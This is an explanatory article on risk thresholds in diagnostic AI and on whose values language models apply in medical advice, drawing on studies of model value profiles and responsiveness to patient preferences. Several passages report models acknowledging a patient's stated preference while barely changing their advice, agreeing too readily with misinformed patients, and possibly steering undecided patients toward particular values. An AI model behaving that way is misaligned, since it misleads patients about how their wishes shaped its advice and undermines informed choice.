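Most image-reading systems produce a score, and the *operating point* is the score at which they report a positive result. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies covering about a million examinations. Where the software used a cut-off to sort or flag examinations, the vendor or the researchers had chosen it for the whole group. Some researchers chose cut-offs to meet a target, such as clearing about half of examinations automatically.

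Small changes in the cut-off can matter. In a Danish simulation by Elhakim and colleagues, included in the review, AI replaced one of two radiologists. When the cut-off was lowered from 9.71 to 9.57 on a ten-point scale, screening found 0.4 more cancers per 1,000 examinations and recalled 6.5 more women, or about 16 extra recalls for each extra cancer. A woman who would accept 19 false alarms to find one cancer would want the lower cut-off, while one who would accept only four would want the higher, so a screening programme with a single cut-off can't satisfy both.

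Choosing the risk threshold that makes the fewest mistakes still involves a value judgement, because it treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) shows this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In the paper's data, a threshold of 31% misclassified the fewest patients. When the researchers used rough estimates of death and serious illness after each kind of error, the threshold fell to 6%. The lower threshold detects 98% of cancers instead of 88%, but it also flags 39% of women with benign tumours instead of 15%.

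Clinicians disagree about this threshold too. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reports thresholds for ADNEX from 5% to 40%, based on discussions with clinicians from several countries. At 5%, a clinician accepts up to 19 false positives for each cancer found, compared with at most 1.5 at 40%.

### Decision curves

*Decision curve analysis* shows how useful a test or model is across a range of thresholds. For each threshold, the analyst calculates

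net benefit = true positives/*n* − (false positives/*n*) × *p*\*/(1 − *p*\*),

where *n* is the number of patients. The last fraction equals *H*/*B*, so it converts false alarms into the same units as detected cases.

Vickers and his co-authors use a hypothetical study of men with a raised level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker for prostate cancer. One in ten has high-grade cancer, the kind that benefits from early treatment. A second test detects 40% of these cancers and gives a false positive in 10% of the other men. If only men who test positive have a biopsy, then for every 100 men, doctors find 4 cancers and do 9 unnecessary biopsies. If all 100 have a biopsy, doctors find all 10 cancers but do 90 unnecessary biopsies.

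| Threshold | Net benefit per 100 men, biopsy after a positive test | Net benefit per 100 men, biopsy for all |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 0 |
| 20% | 1.8 | −12.5 |

Giving nobody a biopsy always scores 0. Men with a 5% threshold do best if everyone has a biopsy, and those with a 20% threshold do best with the test. Giving everyone a biopsy and using the test score the same at a threshold of about 7%. A decision curve plots these results for every threshold in the range, so readers can see which strategy best fits each preference.

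Vickers and colleagues warn against using a decision curve to choose the threshold. Researchers should first agree on a reasonable range of thresholds and then check whether the model does best throughout it. If it does, a hospital can adopt the model without knowing each patient's preferences, although those preferences still determine who should have a biopsy. The range is itself a judgement. They stop at 20% because they think it would be unreasonable to demand a higher risk before a prostate biopsy, so the range excludes a man who would accept one only at 30%.

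### The case for patient-specific thresholds

In a 2022 commentary in *Nature Medicine*, the philosophers Jonathan Birch, Kathleen Creel and Anya Plutynski and the imaging researcher Abhinav Jha made the best-known argument against building a single threshold into diagnostic software. Software needs a threshold to turn a probability of disease into a recommendation, and whoever chooses it must decide how bad a missed disease is compared with a false alarm. Patients differ on this, so a programmer who sets one threshold for all of them makes a decision that should depend on the patient. Birch and his colleagues conclude that software should either give clinicians the probability or adjust its recommendation to the patient's values and attitude to risk.

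Birch and colleagues propose a short questionnaire before screening, modelled on those that financial advisers give investors. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), patients say whether they would rather risk surgical complications from treating a benign tumour or risk missing a cancer. In an article from WashU (2022), Birch argues that well-designed AI could tailor diagnostic criteria to a patient in a way that even a very skilful human reader cannot. The group still wants a clinician involved, partly because most of the patient advocates they surveyed were uncomfortable with AI making decisions alone.

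The argument about who should set the threshold is convincing, but it is harder to turn a patient's attitude into a number. Stanford HAI suggests a threshold of 90% or more for a patient who is averse to treatment. By the formula, that patient would consider an unnecessary intervention at least nine times as bad as missing the disease. Few people would feel that way about a biopsy for a dangerous cancer, and Wynants and colleagues note that thresholds for severe illness rarely exceed 50%. A questionnaire that translated a general dislike of hospitals into a 90% threshold could do more harm than a fixed threshold.

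Birch and his co-authors accept that the wording of questions may affect the answers and that many patients have never heard of overdiagnosis. Some patients will have no preference or will not want to state one, so the software needs a sensible default.

### Could a system report only probabilities?

One reply is that software should estimate the probability and leave the value judgement to people. Philosophers had a similar debate in the 1950s. Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements whenever they decide that the evidence for a hypothesis is strong enough, and Richard Jeffrey answered that scientists need only report how probable the hypothesis is.

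Reporting probabilities preserves information that a single diagnosis discards. Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, imagine a patient with chest pain whose most likely diagnosis is acid reflux, at 52%, but who also has a 30% chance of a serious cause, such as a heart attack or a tear in the aorta. Based on the rates they assume for each condition, the patient has a 5.6% risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days. Someone told only that the diagnosis was reflux would estimate the risk at 0.1%.

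But a probability is useful only if it is accurate, and many scores are not probabilities. A model is *calibrated* if, among patients given a risk of 10%, about 10% have the disease. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every prediction by ten would not change the ranking of patients, but a man with a 40% risk would be told "4%" and might refuse a biopsy. Calibration can also fail when a model moves to a new hospital. In another example from Humpherys and Jones, a model gives a scan a 30% chance of belonging in the more suspicious of two categories. If that category included 10% of scans where the model was developed but includes 40% at the new clinic, the correct figure is 72%.

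Workload is a practical obstacle to fitting diagnostic thresholds to each patient's values. In a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women, described in *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, AI support reduced screen-reading work by 44%. Much of that saving would disappear if a clinician had to discuss a probability with every woman. Software could apply a threshold each woman had chosen in advance, but low thresholds would still produce more recalls. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes hospital teams choosing thresholds partly by how many alerts staff can handle. Staff capacity is a legitimate concern because one patient's false alarm can delay another's care, but it is different from what the individual patient would want.

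Developers also make value judgements before a model produces any probability, when they decide what counts as the disease and whose diagnosis counts as correct. Yu and colleagues give the example of a standard equation for kidney function that, until 2021, guidelines adjusted for whether a patient was Black. The adjustment was meant to improve accuracy, but critics objected that it could delay access to transplants, and a national task force recommended an equation without race. A hospital that reported only the equation's output would still have been relying on a choice about whether to include race.

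Developers should still show the probability, but they should also explain what it refers to and which patients it was tested on. Even then, someone has to choose a threshold.

### Adjustable thresholds in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have mostly fitted adjustable thresholds to patient groups or care settings. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* tested separate thresholds for inpatients and outpatients. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, proposed a way to choose the score below which no radiologist needs to read a mammogram. Neither approach accounts for the individual patient's preferences.

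Users sometimes cannot change the threshold. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* compared two tools at the manufacturers' default thresholds because scores and adjustable thresholds were not available for both products. Where researchers can change the threshold, they often look for a statistical optimum. *Diagnostic Performance of AI-Based Cloud Software Regarding the Detection of Endodontic Findings* reports that lowering a dental system's threshold from 0.50 to 0.09 raised its detection of missed root canals from 70% to 98% but reduced specificity from 99.6% to 88.5%. The researchers chose 0.09 because it maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity, so it reflects a patient's own view no more than the manufacturer's 0.50 does.

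A threshold that fits the patient perfectly can still lead to a bad decision if the predictions are wrong. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) calculated the worst-case loss from different combinations of prediction model and threshold. Using each patient group's own best threshold reduced this loss to zero when the model was correct and data were unlimited, but those same thresholds could be poor choices when the model was flawed. Patient-specific thresholds therefore make it more important to check the predictions.

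### Tests that cannot change treatment

If an 85-year-old man would refuse every treatment for prostate cancer, a biopsy has no decision value for him, however accurate it is, because he would do the same whatever it found.

Before skipping the test, the doctor needs to know that the patient would refuse every treatment. In an example from Mulley and colleagues, Susan's friend declined breast surgery but took hormone therapy, so her diagnosis did affect her treatment. A man who rules out an operation may likewise accept a drug he has not yet heard of.

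A test can also matter for reasons other than treatment. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* uses the broad term "decision threshold" partly because some decisions are about telling a patient that they have an untreatable disease. A diagnosis can help someone plan their remaining time, explain their symptoms or warn relatives about an inherited risk, but another patient might find the knowledge a burden. An analyst can include these effects as utilities, but only after asking the patient.

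### Overdiagnosis

*Overdiagnosis* means finding a disease that would never have harmed the patient. Unlike in a false positive, the disease is present. Vickers and colleagues count low-grade prostate cancer as overdiagnosis, so in their example a biopsy that finds only low-grade cancer is unnecessary. A developer who trained a model to detect any prostate cancer would count the same result as a success.

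Overdiagnosis reduces *B*, because some people with the disease gain nothing from treatment and suffer its side effects. Suppose that, for the two women with a 10% risk, 30% of the cancers a biopsy finds would never have caused trouble, and that treating one of these does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary biopsy. For the first woman, *B* falls from 19 times *H* to 0.7 × 19 − 0.3 × 10, or 10.3 times *H*. Her threshold rises from 5% to about 9%, so her 10% risk still justifies a biopsy. For the second woman, *B* becomes slightly negative, and no probability of cancer is high enough to justify a biopsy that leads automatically to treatment. She might still want a biopsy if she could choose monitoring instead of treatment afterwards.

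In the Swedish trial, radiologists with AI support found 184 invasive cancers, compared with 165 under standard double reading. They also found 60 *in situ* cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 38. Some in situ cancers never become invasive, and doctors cannot reliably tell which ones will. The counts therefore don't show how many of the extra 22 needed treatment. Even if doctors knew, women could reasonably disagree about how many unnecessary treatments they would accept for each dangerous cancer caught early.

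## Whose values do current AI systems apply?

When a large language model advises a patient to have surgery, its advice puts some priorities ahead of others. The model's *default values* are the priorities its advice reflects when it has no information about the patient's own. Researchers have to infer these values from the model's recommendations, whereas a breast-screening programme can look up the cut-off its software uses and ask who chose it.

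### How values enter a system

Yu and colleagues compare two boys whose doctors are considering growth hormone. One is eight years old and shorter than at least 97% of boys his age. He makes almost no growth hormone because of a rare mutation, so the decision to treat him is easy. The other is 14, taller than about one in ten boys his age, and has no known cause for his height. His hormone level peaked at 8 ng/L in a stimulation test, which is low by the American cut-off of 10 but normal in the many countries that use 7. He would need daily injections for two years, with rare side effects, and might grow little or no taller. His doctor might think the treatment isn't worthwhile, while the boy might accept it for even a chance of 2 cm. The insurer and the company that makes the drug also have their own interests.

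The team gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model, the older boy's case three times with the same medical facts, telling it to answer first as the treating physician, then as the insurance company, and then as the parents. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) describes the resulting assessments of risk and benefit as divergent. The model still answers if nobody assigns it a role, and its answer still depends on how it weighs two years of injections against a little extra height.

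Developers shape this default weighting without considering growth hormone. They first choose and filter a huge body of text, then train the model to predict the next word in it. People then write examples of good answers, and others rank the model's answers from best to worst. A second model learns to predict those rankings, and the developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. About 40 contractors did this work for InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4. Their feedback changed the model so much that raters preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

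Training of this kind gives each answer a single score. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Steerable Pluralism* that such a score can reflect people's preferences only on average. As in the surgery example, an average can lead to one recommendation for patients who want different things. It also reflects the preferences of the people who did the ranking, who may not resemble the patients.

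Companies make further choices after training, when they build the model into products and add instructions that the user may never see. An insurer could tell the model to be strict about cost, and a doctor reading its advice on the 14-year-old would have no way of knowing.

### The case for value-flexible AI

McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, gave an early argument about such hidden priorities, using the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. She argues that if a system's value judgements are fixed and covert, medicine risks returning to paternalism, in which the expert decides what is good for the patient. Ranking cancer treatments by expected survival, for instance, would put a few extra months of life ahead of avoiding another round of chemotherapy, whatever the patient preferred. A doctor who saw only the ranking could easily mistake it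 for a purely medical finding.

McDougall calls for making such systems "value-flexible" rather than avoiding them. They would respond to each patient's values and treatment goals and help clinicians with shared decision making. A well-designed system could improve on ordinary practice by getting doctor and patient to discuss values openly.

Flexibility is also a risk, because insurers, not only patients, can use it. Yu and colleagues leave open how steerable a model should be when a physician is using it. McDougall's argument also depends on what language models prioritise and how far their advice changes when a patient tells them something, neither of which anyone had measured in 2019.

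### Fifty clinical dilemmas

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) measures priorities with VALUEPRISM, a set of 50 cases, each with two medically reasonable options. In one case, a baby born at 25 weeks has severe bleeding in the brain and may survive with serious disabilities. The parents want all treatment to continue, while several clinicians worry that the procedures have become disproportionate. The respondent must choose between further intensive care and comfort care.

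The researchers describe what is at stake using four principles of medical ethics: *autonomy* (respecting the patient's wishes), *beneficence* (acting in the patient's interest), *nonmaleficence* (avoiding harm) and *justice* (treating people fairly, including those who need the same resources). These principles differ from a patient's own values. Autonomy, for instance, is the weight someone else gives to the patient's wishes, whatever those wishes are.

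GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, drafted the cases from ones in the medical literature. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts, rejected 60 and edited 24 of the 50 that remained. In January 2026, the researchers gave each case to 12 models ten times. Twenty-five American physicians also answered each case once.

The models rarely changed their answers, and a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases. The physicians were much more divided. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70% of their votes, and a typical case split them about 18 to 7. The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided physicians most. When the researchers removed the instruction to pick one option and retested ten of the models, those models still recommended one in about 99% of their answers.

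Consistency becomes a problem when many people use the same model. A patient who dislikes one doctor's advice can see another doctor, who may well disagree, but a second opinion from the same model will usually repeat the first. Some consistency is desirable, since no patient wants advice that changes at random. The physicians answered only once, so a single physician asked ten times might have been just as consistent.

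On average, the models' explanations mentioned 86% of the principles at stake, counting both sides of each dilemma equally. Someone who read one of these answers would see most of the competing considerations and might not guess that the model would choose the same side nearly every time.

### From choices to priorities

To infer priorities from choices, the researchers first label each option +1 if it promotes a principle, −1 if it violates the principle and 0 if it does neither. For case *i* and principle *v*, the difference Δ<sub>*i*,*v*</sub> is the label of option 1 minus the label of option 2. Suppose intensive care for the baby (option 1) promotes autonomy because the parents asked for it, and comfort care (option 2) violates autonomy. The difference for autonomy is then 2.

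They then look for the weights *w*<sub>*v*</sub> that best explain the choices. If *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of answers that favour option 1, the model is

ln[*p*<sub>*i*</sub>/(1 − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>)] = Σ<sub>*v*</sub> *w*<sub>*v*</sub> × Δ<sub>*i*,*v*</sub>.

In words, each principle pushes the odds towards the option that serves it better, and a principle with a larger weight pushes harder. A second formula converts the four weights into shares that add up to 100%:

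π<sub>*v*</sub> = exp(*w*<sub>*v*</sub>/*T*) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> exp(*w*<sub>*k*</sub>/*T*).

The constant *T* controls how far apart the shares are. The researchers set it to 0.262, the value that best recovered the known priorities of 500 simulated decision-makers.

The table gives the shares for the physicians as a group and for some of the models. GPT-5.6 Sol is a newer OpenAI model that the researchers tested in July 2026.

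| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 12.8% | 16.1% | 32.0% | 39.1% |
| Grok 4 | 8.1% | 43.1% | 8.5% | 40.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 6.9% | 58.5% | 16.9% | 17.7% |
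| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.0% | 68.7% | 13.3% | 5.9% |

All 12 original models gave autonomy less weight than the pooled physicians did. Six gave it less weight than any individual physician did, although each physician's profile is imprecise because it rests on only 50 answers. Across all four principles together, however, eight of the 12 models fell within the distance from the pooled profile that included 95% of the individual physicians. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro, gave autonomy between 6.1% and 12.8% of the weight.

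These percentages exaggerate the difference in behaviour. A 6.1% share does not mean that GPT-5.2 follows the patient's wishes 6% of the time. If we work backwards from the published shares, the formula predicts that when one option promotes autonomy, the other promotes beneficence, and nothing else separates them, GPT-5.2 would pick the autonomy option in about 35% of cases and the physicians in about 53%. If each option also violated the principle that the other promotes, the figures would be about 22% and 56%, which is still a large gap.

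### How far to trust the profiles

Every VALUEPRISM case states what the patient or surrogate wants. The cases therefore test how much weight a model gives to a known wish, but they don't test what it does when the wish is unknown. A good doctor would often respond by asking a question, proposing a compromise or putting off the decision, but the design doesn't allow the respondent to do any of these.

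The profiles depend on the labels, and physicians disagree about those. Eight physicians labelled the cases again without seeing the original labels, and any two agreed only 59% of the time. Most disagreements were about whether a principle was involved at all. When Chandak and colleagues recalculated the profiles with the new labels, the top-ranked principle stayed the same for 6 of the 12 models, and the full ranking stayed the same for only 2. The order of the models by distance from the physicians changed much less. The finding that GPT-5.2 was unusually far from the panel is therefore more reliable than the finding that it puts beneficence first.

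Nor is the panel a standard of correctness. The physicians were volunteers, mostly from academic medical centres, and no patients took part. A model that matched them perfectly could still misjudge what patients want, as physicians themselves do. (OpenAI partly funded the research.)

Model updates can also change the results. GPT-5.6 Sol gave autonomy about twice the share that GPT-5.2 gave it, and its majority recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in 6 of the 50 cases. Its distance from the physicians fell just below the level that had marked GPT-5.2 as an outlier. Beneficence still dominated, but a hospital that had approved GPT-5.2 based on these cases would have been getting somewhat different recommendations by the summer.

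### Different cases, different priorities

Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, found a very different ranking. They wrote 208 dilemmas about rare diseases, each setting two principles against each other, and asked 11 models to reply with a single letter. In one, a woman with a worsening nerve disease asks for an experimental gene therapy that has helped some patients and seriously harmed nearly as many. For each principle, the researchers calculated the share of relevant dilemmas in which a model chose the option that served it.

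Justice ranked first for every model, with rates of 57% to 70%, and autonomy consistently took priority over beneficence when the two conflicted. In VALUEPRISM, justice had the largest share for only 3 of 12 models, and beneficence outweighed autonomy for 11 of them.

The choice of cases probably explains much of this. The cases about justice usually put a committee in charge, such as one that allocates places in a trial. Of three GPT models' answers to these cases, 324 concerned a committee and only 33 concerned a medical team or an individual. A model that associates committees with fairness would favour justice in this test even without a general preference for it. The odds that the GPT models would choose the autonomy option were 5.7 times as high when an individual made the decision as when a committee did, and 3.7 times as high when a medical team did.

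Some of this sensitivity makes sense, since a committee sharing out a scarce drug ought to consider other patients, and a woman deciding about her own treatment has less reason to. But it means that a model's value profile depends partly on the questions. A hospital that tests a model on cases written for doctors cannot assume that the model will weigh things the same way when patients use it at home. Zhao and colleagues can't say which weighting is right, because no clinicians or patients answered their cases. An AI model also wrote the cases, and AI agents playing a clinician and an ethicist criticised them before human reviewers checked the results.

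### Do models act on what patients say?

Basu tested whether models adjust their advice to a patient's stated preferences. The two cases came from notes about patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. One patient was on chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Four models read each case once with no stated preference and once with each of 12 preferences, such as valuing quality of life over length of life or accepting higher risks for a better outcome. This gave 104 trials. The models also rated how aggressive their recommendations were, from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive).

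With no preference stated, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3.0, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro each averaged 2.0. GPT-5.2 rated its advice at 4 for the patient with chest discomfort and 3 for the one on chemotherapy, so a model's average can hide differences between conditions.

When the patient did state a preference, every readable answer from every model included a statement that the preference had been acknowledged. But the average change in ratings was small, ranging from 0.5 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1. Basu concludes that a model can appear to take a patient's values into account while its recommendation barely changes.

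A rating on a five-point scale can move at most four points, so these shifts of 0.5 to 1.1 points are 13% to 27% of the maximum, which matches the paper's results table. The paper's text mistakenly gives 3% to 7%, which dividing by four twice would produce.

Even the corrected percentages understate how responsive the models were. A model can move four points only if it starts at one end of the scale, and none did. DeepSeek-R1 started at 3 in both cases, so it could move at most two points in either direction, and its average shift was about 55% of that maximum. The averages also include four statements, such as a request for a simple plan, that Basu did not expect to make the advice more or less aggressive.

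The starting points help explain which patient statements had the most effect. Claude and Gemini, which started at 2, moved up by two points for patients who wanted to live as long as possible or were willing to take risks. They moved by half a point or less for patients who put quality of life or safety first. GPT-5.2 started higher and showed the opposite pattern, shifting 1.5 points for patients who wanted the safest option and half a point for those who would accept more risk. A cautious model that hardly moves for a cautious patient may already have been giving suitable advice, but Basu's measure cannot distinguish it from a model that ignored the patient.

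Which way the ratings moved is more informative than how far they moved. Eight of the statements should have pushed the rating in a particular direction. DeepSeek-R1's ratings moved the right way for all eight, Claude's and GPT-5.2's for six, and Gemini's for five. The perfect record for acknowledging preferences shows very little, because the models were instructed to take stated preferences into account and were then asked on the answer form whether they had.

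Basu calls the experiment a pilot. With two cases and one answer per condition, a few odd replies could change the results. The models rated their own advice, so a model could change its advice substantially and still give it the same score. Most importantly, no clinician judged how much the advice should have changed. Chest discomfort may need urgent tests whatever the patient thinks about cost or side effects, in which case some of the patient's statements should not change the advice.

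VALUEPRISM offers a partial check with more cases. Chandak and colleagues reversed the phrases that expressed the values in each case, for example by describing a patient who wanted treatment A as wanting treatment B. Three models departed from their usual recommendation in 23% of these trials, compared with 3% when the text stayed the same and under 9% when the researchers only reworded it. The models were clearly responding to the meaning, but most recommendations did not change. Here too, there is no agreed figure for how many should have changed, because a single phrase need not decide a dilemma with several considerations on each side.

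### Prompts that might help

Basu also tried six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 to follow preferences more closely, in the chest discomfort case only. Two raised the number of statements that moved the rating in the right direction from four out of eight to five. One made the model score each treatment option on several criteria. The other made it report its default priorities before advising, an idea borrowed from the Values In the Model label, a proposed disclosure for clinical AI.

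Giving the model worked examples, or asking what it would advise a patient with opposite values, produced larger shifts without improving their direction. Asking it to list the patient's values first made the shifts slightly smaller. Another prompt had a second AI check the recommendation against the patient's values, but the experiment never passed that AI's criticism back to the model, so the criticism couldn't have changed the advice. None of the differences was statistically significant, and an improvement of one statement in eight is too small to guide a hospital's choice of prompt.

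An older and much larger test also favours simple methods. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) collected about 13,000 situations and 5,000 multiple-choice questions on health topics where people's values differ, such as refusing a vaccine. It tested whether models could cover the range of reasonable views, adopt a particular view on request, and match how opinion divides in a population. Telling ChatGPT to consider different perspectives raised the share of relevant values it covered from 27% to 32%. A more elaborate system, in which the main model drew on smaller models trained on the views of different communities, covered only 18%. It also did worse at adopting a requested view, but was more competitive at matching the spread of opinion.

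These coverage figures are far below the 86% in VALUEPRISM, but the two are not comparable. VALUEPRISM counts mentions of four broad principles, while VITAL has about seven narrower values per situation and uses software to detect them. The eight models VITAL tested are also several generations old, and many of its questions come from opinion polls and have little to do with choosing a treatment.

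### Steering by an explicit profile

To steer a language model, Adams and colleagues instead have it score every candidate answer on a list of qualities. A fixed rule, rather than the model, then picks the answer whose scores lie closest to a target profile. Anyone can inspect the scores and the profile separately, much as decision analysis separates probabilities from utilities. On general moral questions and ratings of chatbot answers, the method outperformed several alternatives, including describing the profile in the prompt. The researchers did not test it on treatment decisions.

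The rule would need to change before anyone used it for those. Suppose a patient cares moderately about living longer and a great deal about independence, and a system records this as a target of 0.3 for length of life and 0.9 for independence. Treatment A scores 0.9 on both, and treatment B scores 0.3 for length of life and 0.8 for independence. Treatment B is closer to the target, at a distance of 0.1 against 0.6, so the rule selects it even though A is better on both counts. The error comes from treating a low weight on length of life as a preference for a shorter life. Using the profile as a set of weights and choosing the treatment with the highest weighted total would avoid this, and the method can accommodate such a rule.

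It is still unsettled whether a clinical model can reliably adopt a patient's priorities. Chandak and colleagues cite evidence from outside medicine that steering models has limited effects, but they left testing this on their own dilemmas to later work.

### Draft replies to patients

Default values also affect routine work that poses no obvious ethical dilemma. Many patients now write to their doctors through online portals, and hospitals are interested in using language models to draft replies. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared such drafts with clinicians' replies, using messages from a large academic hospital.

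Without special training, three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers did poorly at drafting replies to 300 real messages. The researchers estimated that a clinician would have kept about 7% of a draft's content, and that the draft contained about a quarter of what the clinician wanted to write. Training the models on 144,000 past conversations raised the share a clinician would keep to 15%, but lowered the share of the clinician's intended content that the draft contained to 16%. The drafts matched the broad themes of the clinicians' replies better than their specific content. Part of the mismatch is harmless, since two good clinicians would also write different replies.

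The models were particularly weak at asking patients for more information. In Connecticut Public's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic*, Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, says that models tend to go straight to a diagnosis and suggest a treatment, where clinicians are more cautious. The three large commercial models in the study, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, received only messages that were partly synthetic, although the article says all six models answered real ones.

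A draft that proposes a drug before anyone has asked a question favours acting over waiting. The clinician can delete the suggestion, but one answering messages late in the evening may leave it in. The study's framework has a similar gap. Its eight themes for the content of good replies include questions about symptoms and questions about medication, but not asking what the patient would prefer.

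### Agreeing too readily

A model can also give a patient's stated preference too much weight. DeepSeek-R1 was the most responsive model in Basu's experiment. When a patient on chemotherapy or one with chest discomfort strongly preferred natural approaches without drugs, it lowered the rating of its advice from 3 to 1, the most conservative score. The rating does not show what the model recommended. The model may have kept every necessary test and treatment, but Basu's measures would have scored it just as well if it had dropped some.

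An angina patient might ask for PCI in the false belief that it will prevent a heart attack. A model that repeats its default advice without mentioning his request has ignored him, but recommending PCI because he asked for it would not serve his underlying aim of avoiding a heart attack. A better answer would correct the belief and then ask whether he still wants the procedure. On a scale that measures how far the recommendation moves towards the request, this answer might score no higher than one that ignores him.

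Zhao and colleagues found that models favour autonomy when an individual is in charge. They worry that a model that simply mirrors the priorities people expect in that setting may not point out when a patient's choice is poorly informed. Human feedback could make this worse if the people who rank answers prefer those that agree with them.

None of these studies compares informed preferences with misinformed ones, so they cannot show how often models agree too readily. A suitable test would use pairs of patients with the same goal and the same request, where one understands the treatment and the other is mistaken about it. A good model would support the first patient's request and correct the second patient's mistake. Studies would need to report both results, because a model that challenged every patient would do well with the misinformed patients and badly with the informed ones.

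Patients who have not yet formed a preference are a harder problem. Basu quotes a warning from the ethicists Allen, Levy and Wilkinson that language models might steer such patients towards "certain value hierarchies". A man newly diagnosed with prostate cancer might read in a model's reply that most people want the tumour out, and a few messages later say that he wants surgery. If the model then recommends surgery because he prefers it, it may only be repeating its own earlier suggestion.

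## How can clinicians and AI systems find out what a patient wants?

A patient who has just received a diagnosis may not have a preference yet, so finding out what they want often means helping them work it out. Clinicians can do this through open conversation, a decision aid or a structured exercise, and AI systems can now take part in each. The results range from a reason in the patient's own words to a set of numerical weights. Any of these methods can also influence the preference it is meant to discover.

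### Open conversation

Open conversation can bring up things that nobody thought to ask about. Two American physicians, James Weinstein and Ogan Gurel, gave an example in the L.A. Times in July 2026. An AI symptom checker had flagged a heart rhythm problem in a retired teacher and favoured an invasive procedure. The teacher arrived frightened and convinced that there was only one correct option, but turned out to care most about avoiding a long recovery and staying well enough to visit grandchildren. Medication and monitoring suited those goals better. A questionnaire might have covered recovery time, but it probably would not have covered visiting grandchildren.

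What a clinician learns about a patient's wishes depends on what the patient volunteers and what the clinician notices, and patients may not mention fear, embarrassment or money. Good counselling can still make patients much more comfortable with a decision. *Evaluation of a Decision Aid in Kidney Care Counseling for Older Adults* measured *decisional conflict*, which is how unsure or uncomfortable someone feels about a decision, on a scale from 0 to 100. Among 51 patients who received counselling without a decision aid, the average fell from 57 to 10. Another 23 patients received counselling and an aid, and their average ended at 9. The aid made no measurable difference because counselling alone had left little conflict to reduce.

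### Decision aids

Decision aids, which can be leaflets, videos or websites, set out the options and help patients think about which benefits and harms matter most to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) is the latest review of these aids from Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence. It covers 209 randomised trials, which involved 107,698 participants and 71 decisions.

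Compared with usual care, decision aids raised scores on knowledge tests by about 12 points out of 100 and nearly doubled the chance that a patient had an accurate idea of the risks. Scores on the decisional conflict scale fell by 10 points for feeling uninformed and by 8 points for being unclear about one's values. The share of patients who left the decision to the clinician fell by 28%. Consultations took a minute and a half longer when clinicians used the aid with the patient, but took no extra time when patients used it beforehand.

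The reviewers assessed preference concordance by whether patients made an informed choice that matched their values. Patients with a decision aid were 1.75 times as likely to do so. If 20 in 100 patients would make such a choice under usual care, 35 in 100 would with an aid. Only 21 of the 209 trials measured this outcome, and Cochrane's plain-language summary, *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, gives this as the reason for only moderate confidence in the result. Regret did not differ between the groups, but this is weak evidence against a benefit because the breast surgery patients in Sepucha's study were about equally content whether or not their operation matched their goals.

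"Usual care" in these trials could mean general information or nothing, which makes an aid look good by comparison. It is harder for an aid to show a benefit in clinics that already inform patients well. *Effectiveness of a patient decision aid for women considering post-mastectomy breast reconstruction* reports no significant difference in decisional conflict between groups, as did two earlier trials that compared online aids with improved standard care. Women in both groups felt equally well informed.

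### Values clarification exercises

Some decision aids describe the options and leave patients to reflect on them. Others include an explicit *values clarification exercise*, in which patients rate, rank or trade off the features of each treatment. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) reviewed randomised trials of 43 such methods. For every 100 patients who did an explicit exercise, about four fewer made a choice that conflicted with their values. Decisional conflict also fell slightly, by a fifth of a standard deviation.

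Four in 100 is a much smaller gain than the Cochrane ratio suggests. The two reviews used different measures and comparison groups, but a likely reason is that most of a decision aid's benefit comes from its information. A patient can't match a treatment to their values without knowing what the treatment does, and Cochrane's measure counts only informed choices.

Researchers know less about which exercise to use. *A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification* (van Til, Peay and colleagues, ISPOR, 2026) covers 50 studies of exercises that measure people's preferences numerically. Only nine were randomised trials, and only ten involved patients facing the decision at the time. The exercises took from under 3 minutes to over 30. Most users liked them, although some found them confusing or overloaded with information.

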